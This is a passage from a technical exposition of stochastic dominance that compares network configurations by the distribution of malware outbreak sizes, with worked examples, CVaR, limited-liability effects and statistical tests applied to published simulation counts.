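One direction is immediate, because max(x − t, 0) is such a function. It is zero up to t and then rises at a constant rate. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) calls functions of this form hinges.

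For the other direction, we build any convex d out of hinges, as the earlier proof built d out of steps. List the possible losses under both configurations as x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ, and let mᵢ be the slope of d between xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ. At each of these losses,

d(x) = d(x₀) + m₁ max(x − x₀, 0) + (m₂ − m₁) max(x − x₁, 0) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) max(x − xₙ₋₁, 0).

Each hinge adds the change in slope at its threshold. Taking averages gives

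E[d(X)] = d(x₀) + m₁ e(x₀) + (m₂ − m₁) e(x₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) e(xₙ₋₁).

The slope m₁ is nonnegative because d never decreases, and the differences between successive slopes are nonnegative because d is convex, so lowering the expected excesses can't raise the sum. With d(x) = x² and losses of 0, 10 and 20, the slopes are 10 and 30, so the expected disutility is 10 e(0) + 20 e(10). This equals 100 for J and 200 for K, the same values as a direct calculation gives.

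Economists usually define risk aversion in terms of wealth rather than losses. A risk-averse person has a *concave* utility function u, so an extra dollar is worth less the richer the person is. If someone with wealth w loses x, the disutility is d(x) = −u(w − x). Writing u as a function of the loss mirrors its graph from left to right, which keeps it concave, and the minus sign turns the graph upside down, which makes it convex. Convex disutility of losses and concave utility of wealth therefore describe the same attitude to risk. Convex disutility includes the risk-neutral case d(x) = x, in which only the mean loss matters.

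### The textbook formula for gains

Most textbooks define second-order dominance for gains. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula, in which X dominates Y if, for every threshold, the area to its left is no larger under F_X than under F_Y. This area is the average shortfall below the threshold, which a cautious investor wants to keep small.

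This formula gives wrong answers if losses are entered unchanged. It ranks a certain loss of 10 machines above a certain loss of 5, because 10 would be the better gain. Reversing the inequality ranks that pair correctly but puts K above J, because the reversed formula describes people who seek risk in losses. *The Increasing Convex Order and the Trade–off of Size for Risk* (Liu and Meyer, 2017) covers the converse case. It applies the order that suits risk-averse people facing losses to gains, where that order describes risk lovers.

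The error is easy to miss when two configurations have the same mean. The average shortfall below t equals t minus the mean plus e(t), so with equal means both areas rank the pair the same way, and the unchanged formula correctly puts J above K. Multiplying every loss by −1 before using the textbook formula avoids the error, because it reverses the inequality and moves the area to the other end of the distribution. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this with prediction errors.

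### Spreading a loss without changing its mean

K is what remains of J after someone moves half the probability from 10 down to 0 and half up to 20. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, call a change that moves probability outwards and leaves the mean alone a *mean-preserving spread*. They asked when one uncertain quantity is more variable than another and considered four answers:

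- It has the same distribution as the other plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever value the other takes.
- Every risk-averse person prefers the other.
- It has more weight in the tails, in the sense that a series of mean-preserving spreads leads to it from the other.
- It has a larger variance.

They proved that the first three agree for distributions on a bounded interval, and that all three amount to second-order dominance with equal means. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992) fixed a mistake in the proof by using a simpler spread that changes the probabilities of three losses instead of four. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected an error in the original construction of the spreads and found that all the conclusions still held.

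Configurations B and A from the first section illustrate this noise. B loses 4 or 6 machines with equal chance, and A loses 0, 5, 10 or 15 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both have a mean of 5. Suppose we replace each loss of 4 under B with a random loss of 0, 5 or 15 (probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, mean 4), and each loss of 6 with a random loss of 0, 5 or 10 (probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, mean 6). The result has the same distribution as A. A is therefore equivalent to B plus a gamble that changes the loss by zero on average, and a risk-averse person would not want that gamble.

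The fourth answer, a larger variance, differs from the others because it need not come from mean-preserving spreads, although such spreads always raise the variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that any convex disutility function that isn't quadratic ranks some distributions with equal means differently from how variance ranks them. Variance is reliable for some families of distributions, including the normal. Guan, Huang and Wang (2024) cite a standard result in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* that if two losses are normally distributed, one with no higher mean and no higher variance than the other is at least as good for every risk-averse person. But outbreak sizes are rarely close to normal, since many outbreaks die out at once and a few reach most of the network.

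If the means differ, a first-order deterioration and a mean-preserving spread can always turn the better loss distribution into the worse one, a classical result that *Separation Theorems for Increasing Convex and Weak 3-Convex Orders* (2026) restates. An operator can therefore explain any second-order ranking to a manager by saying that the rejected option has larger losses, more uncertainty or both.

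Guan and colleagues weaken the condition on the noise. They require only that, for every x, the extra loss averages zero or more across all cases in which the original loss is at least x. The stricter condition requires an average of zero or more at each value of the original loss. Suppose a network loses 2 or 10 machines with equal chance, and a change to it turns these losses into 1 and 11. The change fails the stricter condition because it saves 1 machine in the mild case. It meets the weaker one because it adds 1 machine in the severe case and averages zero over both cases, so no risk-averse operator should want it.

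### Checking dominance with a few numbers

A simple sufficient condition is the *single-crossing test*, which *Variance Contracts* (2020) attributes to Karlin and Novikoff (1963). One configuration dominates another if its mean loss is no higher and their exceedance curves cross only once, with the dominant configuration's curve lower above the crossing point.

The test works because the first configuration's expected excess is never higher than the second's. As the threshold t moves left from the far right to the crossing, the area under the first configuration's exceedance curve grows more slowly, so its advantage increases. Left of the crossing the area grows faster, and the advantage shrinks until t is below every possible loss. There the expected excess is the mean minus t, so the remaining advantage equals the difference between the means, which is not negative. J and K pass the test,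 with a crossing at 10. B and D also pass (D loses 1 machine with probability 0.1 and 11 with probability 0.9). B's exceedance probability is higher than D's from 1 to 4 and lower from 4 to 11, and its mean is 5 against D's 10.

When the curves cross more often, it is enough to check e(t) at every possible loss of either configuration, because the expected excess is a straight line between those losses. An example is Configuration C, which loses 9 machines with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1.

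| Threshold t | e_A(t) | e_C(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 |

A dominates C, although their exceedance probabilities cross at 9 and again at a higher threshold. As the threshold rises from 0, A's advantage shrinks to 0.2 at the first crossing and then grows again. Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa (2025) shorten the check in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* by proving that the two e(t) curves need to be compared only at thresholds where their slopes are equal. The slope of e(t) is −S(t), so for losses these are the thresholds where the exceedance probabilities meet or cross.

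First-order dominance ranked only one of the six pairs among A, B, C and D, placing B above C. Second-order dominance also ranks B above A, B above D and A above C. The ranking of A above C does not hold for the operator whose service stops once 10 machines are lost, because a disutility that jumps at 10 and then stays flat is not convex.

C and D remain unranked, despite their equal means and variances. The expected excess is lower for C at t = 9 (1.0 versus 1.8) but lower for D at t = 11 (0 versus 0.8). Any unranked pair has two such thresholds, and the hinges at those thresholds are convex disutility functions that rank the pair in opposite orders. The criterion therefore leaves a pair unranked only if some risk-averse people would choose differently from others.

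### Averages of the worst outcomes

Banks and insurers often summarise a loss distribution by its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall or tail value at risk. This is the average loss over a given worst share of outcomes. For configuration A, the worst 30 per cent consists of 15 machines with probability 0.1 and 10 with probability 0.2, so the average is (1.5 + 2)/0.3, or about 11.7. If only part of an outcome's probability is needed to fill the share, only that part counts.

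| Worst share of outcomes | Average under A | Average under C |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 19 |
| 30% | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| 50% | 9 | 11 |
| 100% | 5 | 10 |

A's average is lower in every row, and this also holds for every share in between. Second-order dominance is equivalent to having a CVaR that is no higher at any share and lower at some. The reason is that each quantity determines the other. If CVaR(q) is the average of the worst share q, then

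CVaR(q) = the minimum over t of t + e(t)/q,

e(t) = the maximum over q of q × (CVaR(q) − t), counting zero for q = 0.

If one loss has a lower expected excess than another at every threshold, it also has a lower average over every worst share of outcomes, and the converse holds. An operator who reports CVaR at one level, such as the worst 5 per cent, is making only one of the comparisons that second-order dominance requires. First-order dominance is harder to satisfy because it compares the quantiles themselves rather than their averages.

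Nitsure and colleagues found this difference useful in ranking language models. They combined eight automatic measures of answer quality into one score, where higher was better, and computed it for 5,000 samples. The quantiles did not clearly order the models, but the averages of the lowest scores separated them more clearly and showed Flan-T5 to be the riskiest. Flan-T5 ranked close to last under the dominance-based orders but sixth by mean win rate, a common measure that does not account for how badly a model fails.

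### Better on average but worse at the extreme

One configuration can dominate another only if its mean loss is no higher and its worst possible loss is no greater. The first condition holds because e(t) equals the mean minus t when t lies below every possible loss. The second holds because, if the dominating configuration had the greater worst possible loss, its expected excess would be positive at any threshold between the two worst losses, while the other's would be zero.

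Second-order dominance therefore never ranks two configurations when one has the lower mean loss and the other has the lower worst loss. Suppose the operator can replace J with M, a configuration that manages all machines from one central server. Patches arrive faster under M, so an outbreak infects only 5 machines 99 per cent of the time. In the other 1 per cent, the attacker takes over the server and infects all 20. M's mean loss is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 20 = 5.15 machines, about half of J's, but its worst loss is twice as large.

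| Disutility function d(x) | Expected disutility of J | Expected disutility of M | Better configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 5.15 | M |
| x² | 100 | 28.75 | M |
| x⁷ | 10,000,000 | 12,877,344 | J |
| max(x − 10, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | J |

All four functions are convex. The last fits an operator with ten spare machines, who can absorb a loss of 10 without harm but not a loss of 20. More generally, a risk-averse operator prefers J only if going from 5 infected machines to 20 is more than 100 times as bad as going from 5 to 10. That may be true of a hospital that can't treat patients without a network, but most offices would surely choose M.

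Lowering the probability of M's bad case does not make M dominate J. Even if the chance of losing all 20 machines is one in a million, M's worst case is still worse than J's, and the operator with ten spare machines still prefers J. Third-order dominance adds an assumption about how the disutility curve bends, but it also requires the dominant option's worst case to be no worse than the other's, so M does not dominate J under that criterion either.

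M's average loss is 20 over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, 10 over the worst 3 per cent and 8 over the worst 5 per cent, while J's is always 10. M is therefore better if the average covers more than the worst 3 per cent, and J is better if it covers less. *On partial stochastic comparisons based on tail values at risk* (2024) shows that if two distribution functions cross a finite number of times, one configuration is at least as good for every small enough share of worst outcomes.

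### Are operators risk-averse?

Everything beyond first-order dominance depends on convex disutility, but people facing losses often don't behave as if their disutility were convex. In what psychologists call the *reflection effect*, people who prefer a certain gain to a gamble tend to prefer a gamble to a certain loss, even if the gamble has the larger expected loss. Such people would choose K over J.

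De Wit, Pieters and colleagues (2021), in *Biases in Security Risk Management*, gave a sample of security professionals the original choices about money from prospect theory research, including tests of the reflection effect, and versions about preventing incidents. The professionals were about as prone to biases as lay people, although some biases were weaker in the security versions. *Measuring Attitude* (2016) also found that describing a decision in terms of gains or losses affects professionals' attitudes to risk.

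These findings are a weaker objection to the criterion because people's choices depend on how the options are described. J can be described as losing 10 of 20 machines or as keeping 10 running. K can be described as losing either none or all 20, or as keeping either all 20 or none. An operator who prefers K under one description and J under the other has no settled attitude to risk for a criterion to reflect. The findings still show that a second-order ranking may not match what security staff would choose unaided.

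A better objection is that some operators have good reasons for a disutility that isn't convex. If a service stops once more than 5 machines are down, it always stops under J but only half the time under K. If attackers want one confidential file that every machine holds, the first infection causes nearly all the damage. These operators can rely only on first-order dominance.

The unit of loss matters for the same reason. Unlike a first-order ranking, a second-order ranking is sure to hold after machines are converted into money only if the cost is convex. Suppose any outbreak requires a $100,000 emergency team, and each infected machine costs another $1,000. J then costs $110,000 for certain, while K costs nothing or $120,000, with a mean of $60,000. K has the lower mean and J the lower worst loss, so dominance no longer ranks them. An operator who cares about money should convert the losses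 before testing for dominance.

### When the firm does not bear the whole loss

Even a firm with risk-averse owners may have good reason to choose K, because it can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. A loss x therefore costs a firm with assets w only the smaller of x and w. This cost rises with x until x reaches w and is flat after that, so it isn't convex in x.

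Suppose each infected machine causes $1 million of harm to the firm's customers, and the firm is liable for all of it and has $10 million in assets.

| Configuration | Total harm ($ million) | Paid by the firm | Left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| K | 0 or 20 | 0 or 10 | 0 or 10 |

J second-order dominates K in total harm, but K first-order dominates J in the firm's own payments, because the firm pays $10 million for certain under J and only half the time under K. Anyone who considers only the firm's payments should therefore choose K, however much they dislike risk. If the firm's assets are between $10 million and $20 million, K has the lower mean payment but the higher worst payment, so neither option dominates for the firm. J dominates for the firm only if its assets are at least $20 million, enough to cover the full loss.

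Customers bear the part of the loss above w, which on average is the expected excess e(w). This average is zero under J and $5 million under K. If one configuration second-order dominates another in total harm, it never leaves outsiders with more unpaid harm on average, whatever the firm's assets are. The firm ignores this part of the area under S(x), so it can rank the configurations the opposite way. First-order dominance in total harm avoids this conflict, because a cap on payments can't reverse the ranking. Removing a link in the simple malware model, for example, therefore never increases the firm's expected disutility from its payments, not counting the cost of the change itself.

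Shavell shows that the conflict affects how much firms spend on prevention. If injurers are liable for any harm they cause, those with very low assets take no care, and the rest take more care the more assets they have. Making them liable only for negligence gives a stronger incentive, because taking proper care frees them from liability. The problem remains even when firms are risk-averse. According to *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, by Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, a risk-averse firm with limited liability always takes more risk than it would under full liability, and when its value is below a certain level, it "bets for resurrection" by investing as much as it can in the risky project.

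The strength of this objection depends on who suffers the loss. If malware destroys only the firm's own machines, and the firm can afford to replace them all, the firm bears the total loss and the objection fails. The objection is most serious for small firms that hold other people's data or run systems that others depend on. For these firms, the criterion can rank the same two configurations in opposite orders, depending on whether it is applied to the firm's payments or to the total harm. A regulator should use the total harm, because using the firm's payments would count shifting losses to customers as an improvement.

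Liability insurance could make the two rankings agree, but firms with few assets have little reason to buy it. In the example, full cover for K would cost the firm $10 million at a fair price, compared with an expected payment of $5 million without cover. Shavell proves that risk-neutral injurers whose assets are below the possible harm never buy such insurance, and that risk-averse ones buy none if their assets are below a critical level. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, question limited liability itself for harm to outsiders, which is conventionally defended as necessary for efficient capital financing. Shavell (2005) later considers requiring a minimum level of assets from anyone engaging in a risky activity. In the example, a minimum of $20 million would make J the dominant choice for the firm as well, but it would also exclude smaller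 firms, including those whose services are worth more than the harm they risk.

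## Two simulated malware outbreaks compared

Rass and colleagues printed all the outbreak sizes from their two simulated configurations of a 20-machine network, so anyone can check how the two rank. These distributions come from a sample, unlike those of the invented configurations above, and their curves cross by a margin too small to see on most graphs. Rass and colleagues do not say how the configurations differ, so a coupling argument like the one for removed links is unavailable and the comparison has to rely on the counts.

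### The percolation simulation

The original 2016 version of the paper cites König (2016), *Error Propagation Through a Network With Non-Uniform Failure*, as the source of the counts. König models an outbreak as *percolation*, like a liquid seeping through porous rock. The ring of four machines in the section on first-order dominance was a small example, with the same probability for every link. König sorts the links into classes, each with its own probability, because some links are better protected than others.

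König derives formulas and leaves simulation algorithms to later work. König, Rass and colleagues, in *Risk Propagation Analysis and Visualization using Percolation Theory*, give an algorithm that is probably close to the one behind the table, since it also counts infections after a fixed period:

1. Mark one machine as infected and the rest as healthy, and set a clock to zero.
2. Go through the links that lead out of each infected machine. The malware crosses a link of class k, such as e-mail or a USB stick, with probability pₖ and infects the machine at the other end.
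3. After each attempt, move the clock forward by a random pause.
4. Stop when the clock passes a time limit T, and count the infected machines.

Infected machines never recover, which the authors intend as a worst case. Infected machines also keep trying to infect their neighbours until the run ends, whereas the simple model allowed one attempt per neighbour. The share of runs that end with a given number of infected machines is an estimate of the probability of that outbreak size.

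### Where the curves cross

The first two columns of counts come from Rass and colleagues. The next two are running totals, and dividing them by 1,000 gives F(x). No run ended with only one infected machine.

| Outbreak size x | Runs, config. 1 | Runs, config. 2 | Runs of at most x, config. 1 | Runs of at most x, config. 2 | Difference (1 minus 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
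| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 13 | +1 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 18 | +1 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 26 | +2 |
| 10 | 6 | 25 | 34 | 51 | −17 |
| 11 | 13 | 33 | 47 | 84 | −37 |
| 12 | 22 | 39 | 69 | 123 | −54 |
| 13 | 29 | 85 | 98 | 208 | −110 |
| 14 | 44 | 131 | 142 | 339 | −197 |
| 15 | 86 | 160 | 228 | 499 | −271 |
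| 16 | 135 | 164 | 363 | 663 | −300 |
| 17 | 182 | 150 | 545 | 813 | −268 |
| 18 | 245 | 113 | 790 | 926 | −136 |
| 19 | 173 | 64 | 963 | 990 | −27 |
| 20 | 37 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Neither configuration first-order dominates the other, because their cumulative distribution functions cross. Configuration 2 looks much safer because the malware infected at most 15 machines in about half of its runs, compared with fewer than a quarter of configuration 1's. But for every x from 2 to 9, configuration 1 had slightly more runs with at most x infected machines.

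Some non-decreasing disutility function must therefore favour configuration 1. One example counts any outbreak of more than 4 machines as a failure and any smaller outbreak as a success. Configuration 1 failed in 996 runs and configuration 2 in all 1,000, so an operator with this disutility would find both nearly useless. Most other functions favour configuration 2. Even d(x) = log x does, although under it an increase from 5 to 10 infected machines is as bad as an increase from 10 to 20.

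Rass and colleagues also prefer configuration 2, because their own ranking rule compares the worst outcomes first, and configuration 2 infected the whole network in only 10 runs, against 37 for configuration 1. They say configuration 2 is safer above a threshold of 9 machines. By their definition, it should therefore be no more likely than configuration 1 to infect more than 9 machines, but it did so in 974 runs, against 972 for configuration 1. The correct threshold for these counts is 10. They call their thresholds approximate, and a difference of two runs hardly matters in practice.

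### The second-order ranking

By the single-crossing test, configuration 2 second-order dominates configuration 1, at least if the sample proportions are the true probabilities. Its mean outbreak is 15.237 machines, compared with 16.635 for configuration 1. The curves cross once, and above the crossing configuration 2 has the lower exceedance probability.

The last column of the table shows by how much. The expected excess e(t) is the sum of the exceedance probabilities from t upwards, so the difference between the two configurations at t is the sum of that column from t upwards, divided by 1,000. From 10 to 19, the differences in favour of configuration 2 add up to 1,417. The differences against it, from 2 to 9, add up to only 19. As the threshold moves down from 20, configuration 2's advantage therefore grows to 1.417 machines at t = 10 and then shrinks slightly to 1.398, the difference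 between the means. (The violation ratio is 19/1,436, or about 1.3 per cent.)

| Threshold t | e(t), config. 1 | e(t), config. 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.635 | 15.237 |
| 5 | 11.641 | 10.237 |
| 10 | 6.721 | 5.304 |
| 15 | 2.111 | 1.109 |
| 19 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

Every risk-averse operator should therefore choose configuration 2 if the two cost the same to run. Configuration 2 also did better in the worst tenth of the runs, losing 18.8 machines on average, compared with 19.4 for configuration 1.

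The textbook formula for gains would miss this ranking. It compares the areas under F(x), accumulated from the left, and ranks one configuration above the other only if its area is never larger. At a threshold of 10, configuration 2 has the smaller area, by 0.019, but by a threshold of 12 configuration 1 has the smaller area, and this remains true at all higher thresholds. The formula therefore gives no ranking, and reversing the inequality doesn't help because the areas still change order. An analyst who enters these losses into software written for investment returns, without first making them negative, may wrongly conclude that neither configuration has second-order dominance.

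### How far 1,000 runs pin down the curves

Rass and colleagues leave statistical inference to later work. Another 1,000 runs of each configuration would give different counts, and the crossing depends on very few runs. Its largest gap is at 5 machines, where configuration 1 has 9 runs and configuration 2 has 3.

One way to allow for this is to draw a band around each sample curve that is likely to contain the whole true curve. For n independent runs, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95 per cent band with a half-width of

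√(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)),

which is about 4.3 percentage points for n = 1,000. Arza and colleagues note that if both bands are to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, each needs a confidence level of √0.95, or about 97.5 per cent. This widens them to 4.7 points on either side.

The largest gap in favour of configuration 2 is 30 points, at 16 machines, and the two bands do not overlap from 13 to 18 machines. The largest gap against it is 0.6 points, far smaller than the width of either band. The sample is therefore compatible with either a real crossing or no crossing.

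A band of constant width is rather crude at the ends of the distribution, where the proportions are close to 0 or 1 and vary less from sample to sample. Comparing the small outbreaks directly is a fairer test of configuration 1's apparent advantage there. If outbreaks were equally likely to stop at 5 machines or fewer under both configurations, each of the 12 runs that did so would be equally likely to come from either one, and configuration 1 would have at least 9 of them about 7 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of a crossing, and it is weaker still because 5 is the size with the largest gap.

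### Testing for dominance

Statistical tests of dominance differ in their *null hypothesis*, the assumption that is kept unless the data contradict it. The more common tests assume dominance. Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, developed tests of this kind for dominance of any order. These tests resemble the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples by the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions.

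The test for first-order dominance uses the largest gap that is evidence against the null hypothesis. With 1,000 runs per configuration, it rejects dominance at the 5 per cent level if this gap is more than about 5.5 percentage points. It therefore rejects the hypothesis that configuration 1 dominates, for which the gap is 30 points, but does not reject the hypothesis that configuration 2 dominates, for which the gap is 0.6 points.

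A failure to reject dominance does not show that configuration 2 dominates. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) calls inferring dominance from such a result "simply wrong", because the result means only that there is too little evidence against dominance.

Failure to reject dominance can mean little, as the malware counts show. If configuration 2 had produced no outbreaks of 9 machines or fewer, while configuration 1 still had its 28, the gap would be 2.8 percentage points and the test would still not reject dominance. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) allows one exception, for tests with high power, meaning those that would very probably have detected a violation. This test would need about 83,000 runs per configuration to detect a gap of 0.6 percentage points. That many runs is feasible for a network of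 20 machines, so more computing time could probably have settled whether the curves cross.

Other tests start from the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical and look for evidence that one dominates. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* points out that these tests assume the distributions are ordered. They would favour configuration 2 here, but only because they assume that the distributions do not cross.

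### Testing for non-dominance

*Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that dominance does not hold. If the data contradict that hypothesis, dominance is the only possibility left.

They explain the difference using distributions with only three possible values, a small, a medium and a large loss. Dominance then depends on comparing two probabilities, that of a small loss and that of at most a medium loss. Dominance can be rejected if either comparison clearly contradicts it, whereas rejecting non-dominance requires both comparisons to clearly support dominance. If one comparison clearly supports dominance and the other shows a difference close to zero, neither hypothesis can be rejected. This happens with the malware data, where configuration 2 has a large advantage in the upper part of the distribution but there is almost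 no difference in the lower part.

For more than three values, Davidson and Duclos calculate a t statistic at each value by dividing the difference between the two sample proportions by its standard error. They use the smallest t as the test statistic because dominance requires every comparison to hold. At the 5 per cent level, the smallest t must exceed 1.645.

| At most x machines | Config. 2 minus config. 1 (points) | Standard error (points) | t |
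|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −1.7 |
| 9 | −0.2 | 0.72 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 1.10 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 30.0 | 2.13 | 14.1 |
| 19 | 2.7 | 0.67 | 4.0 |

Over the full range, the smallest t is negative, so the data do not support first-order dominance. From 10 to 19 machines, the smallest t is 1.9, which is enough to reject non-dominance on that range. Davidson and Duclos call this *restricted dominance*, and they treat the lowest point at which the test still rejects non-dominance much like the end of a confidence interval. Here that point is 10 machines at the 5 per cent level and 11 at the 1 per cent level.

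Restricted dominance is enough for some operators. If an operator has ten spare machines and doesn't mind losing them, the disutility function is flat up to 10, and the differences below 10 don't affect the choice. This operator can choose configuration 2 without any assumption about risk aversion. Davidson and Duclos make a similar argument about poverty, where one may hold that everyone below a survival income is equally deprived. They also distinguish a range chosen for such reasons from one that only reflects the amount of data.

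The same method gives a much stronger result for second-order dominance. If we replace the proportions with expected excesses, the smallest t over all thresholds is 4.0, which occurs at thresholds of 19 machines and above. At thresholds below every possible outbreak size, where only the means matter, t is about 12. The data therefore support the second-order ranking over the whole range but do not settle whether first-order dominance holds.

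#### Why the extremes resist testing

A test of non-dominance may be unable to show that one configuration first-order dominates another, even when it does. Davidson and Duclos prove that such a test can never show dominance over the full range of a continuous distribution, such as a monetary loss that can take any value. Both cumulative distribution functions are 0 at the bottom of the range and 1 at the top, so the difference between them is zero at each end.

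If the sample shows dominance, the smallest observed loss belongs to the better configuration. One of that configuration's n runs is at or below this loss, and none of the other's are. The difference between the two proportions is therefore 1/n. Its standard error is also almost exactly 1/n, so t is about 1 + 1/(2n). For 1,000 runs, t is 1.0005, and more runs only bring it closer to 1, well below the critical value of 1.645.

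Because outbreak sizes are whole numbers, several runs can share the most extreme value, which helps the comparison if enough of them do. In the malware data, 37 runs of configuration 1 and 10 of configuration 2 infected all 20 machines. That is enough at the upper end, and it gives the t of 4.0 in the last row of the table. Only one run had the smallest outbreak, 2 machines, so the data cannot establish anything at the lower end.

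The difficulty comes from the definition of dominance as much as from the tests. If configuration 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of stopping at 2 machines and configuration 2 has none, configuration 2 does not first-order dominate configuration 1, even if it is much better otherwise. No sample of ordinary size could reveal such a small chance.

### Outcomes that never occurred

Outbreaks that stop at 4 machines or fewer could still occur under configuration 2, although none of its 1,000 runs produced one. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.003, so seeing none is still consistent with a probability of about 0.3 per cent. Configuration 1 had four such outbreaks, or 0.4 per cent. The true probability could easily be 0.2 per cent under both.

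Missing large outbreaks in a simulation can reverse a decision, whereas missing small ones does little harm. The malware data include the worst case, because both configurations sometimes lost all 20 machines. A simulation could miss the worst case for configuration M from the previous section, which usually loses 5 machines but loses all 20 if an attacker takes over its central server. If the chance of a takeover were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, a simulation of 1,000 runs would contain no takeover about 37 per cent of the time. M would then lose 5 machines in every run and appear to first-order dominate J, which always loses 10, even though M can lose 20.

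Doubling the number of runs only halves the bound. To bound the probability of an unseen disaster at one in a million, an operator would need about 3 million runs without one. Knowledge of how the system works is often a better guide. Anyone who knows that M has a central server can add the takeover to the distribution by hand, although its probability will be a guess.

### Using the same random numbers for both configurations

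The calculations so far assume that the two sets of runs are independent. A simulation can improve the comparison by pairing the runs, so that run 1 of each configuration uses the same random numbers, run 2 of each uses another shared set, and so on. This applies the coupling described in the section on first-order dominance.

Suppose the runs had been paired in this way, and the 3 small outbreaks under configuration 2 had occurred in the same runs as 3 of the 9 under configuration 1. Those 3 pairs would give no evidence about which configuration is better at stopping outbreaks early. In the other 6 pairs, only configuration 1 would have kept the outbreak small. If neither configuration had an advantage, the probability of all 6 favouring configuration 1 would be 1/64, or 1.6 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for independent runs. The same totals would then be much stronger evidence of a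 crossing. The published table contains only totals, so it does not show whether the runs were paired.

The standard errors above would be wrong for paired samples, because Davidson and Duclos assume independent samples. *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, 2003) presents a test that allows the compared options to depend on each other. The test finds its critical values by subsampling, which means recalculating the test statistic on many smaller parts of the data.

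### Errors that more runs do not cure

All these methods measure only how far the sample may be from the simulation's own probabilities. If the simulation misrepresents a real outbreak, running it a million times makes the estimates very precise but does not correct that error.

One source of error is the estimated probability that malware crosses each link. König shows how sensitive outbreak size can be to these probabilities in a large network with random links. The size depends on s, the average number of links per machine over which the malware would spread. If s is less than 1, the average outbreak infects 1/(1 − s) machines, which is 5 for s = 0.8 and 10 for s = 0.9. An error of about a tenth in the link probabilities can therefore double the estimated outbreak size. If s is greater than 1, the outbreak may spread without limit. A network of 20 machines won't follow this formula exactly,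 but its outbreaks can be similarly sensitive.

These probabilities often come from expert opinion. König and colleagues suggest a rule that is easy to apply. It places the ratings "low", "medium" and "high" at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and sets the link probability to the share of opinion above 1/2. If one expert in five says "high" and the others say "low", the malware crosses the link with probability 0.2. If all five say "low", the probability is 0, so the malware never crosses the link, even though every expert thinks there is some risk.

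Mistakes in the program are another source of error. König and colleagues define λ as the average number of infection attempts per unit of time, so the average pause between attempts should be 1/λ. But their printed formula for drawing a pause is −λ log r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and this averages λ. A program that used this formula would make the malware spread more slowly as traffic increased. The formula may be only a misprint, but if the program contains the same error, no test on the simulated outbreak sizes would detect it.

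The size of an outbreak also depends on where it starts. In *Automatically Protecting Network Communities by Malware Epidemiology*, Wang, Welding and Chung (2020) simulated about 80,000 outbreaks, 20 from each of 4,039 Facebook users in a network they divided into eight communities. Of the outbreaks that began in one community, 23.2 per cent stayed below 20 infections, compared with 3.4 per cent of those that began in another. A ranking based on one starting point may therefore not hold for another.

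An operator can deal with much of this uncertainty by repeating the comparison for different link probabilities and starting points. If configuration 2 dominates in every case, it also dominates when the operator is unsure which case is true, because averaging over the cases preserves the inequalities. This holds for both first-order and second-order dominance, provided each case has the same probability under both configurations.

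Attackers can break that condition by choosing their method after they have seen the configuration. König and colleagues acknowledge that purely probabilistic models are not enough for security risks that involve hostile actors. In the malware example, a little adaptation could upset the ranking. Suppose attackers find a weakness that only configuration 2 has and use it to infect all 20 machines in a share q of attacks, while the other attacks go as simulated. Configuration 2 then loses the whole network with probability q + (1 − q) × 0.010. Once q is more than about 2.7 per cent, this exceeds configuration 1's 3.7 per cent, and second-order dominance fails. Configuration 2 would keep the lower mean until q reached about 29 per cent, so an operator who cares only about the average loss could tolerate far more adaptation than one who fears losing the whole network.

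## Near-dominance when distributions cross

When two loss distributions cross, an operator can leave the pair unranked and report the *undominated set*, which is every configuration that no other on the list dominates. Of the configurations A, B, C and D from the first section, only C is first-order dominated, so the set is A, B and D. For risk-averse operators, second-order dominance reduces it to B.

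Anyone whose preferences belong to the relevant class can ignore the configurations outside the set. If the list is finite, each of those configurations is dominated by some member of the set, so ignoring them never rules out a better choice. Choosing among the members requires more information about preferences.

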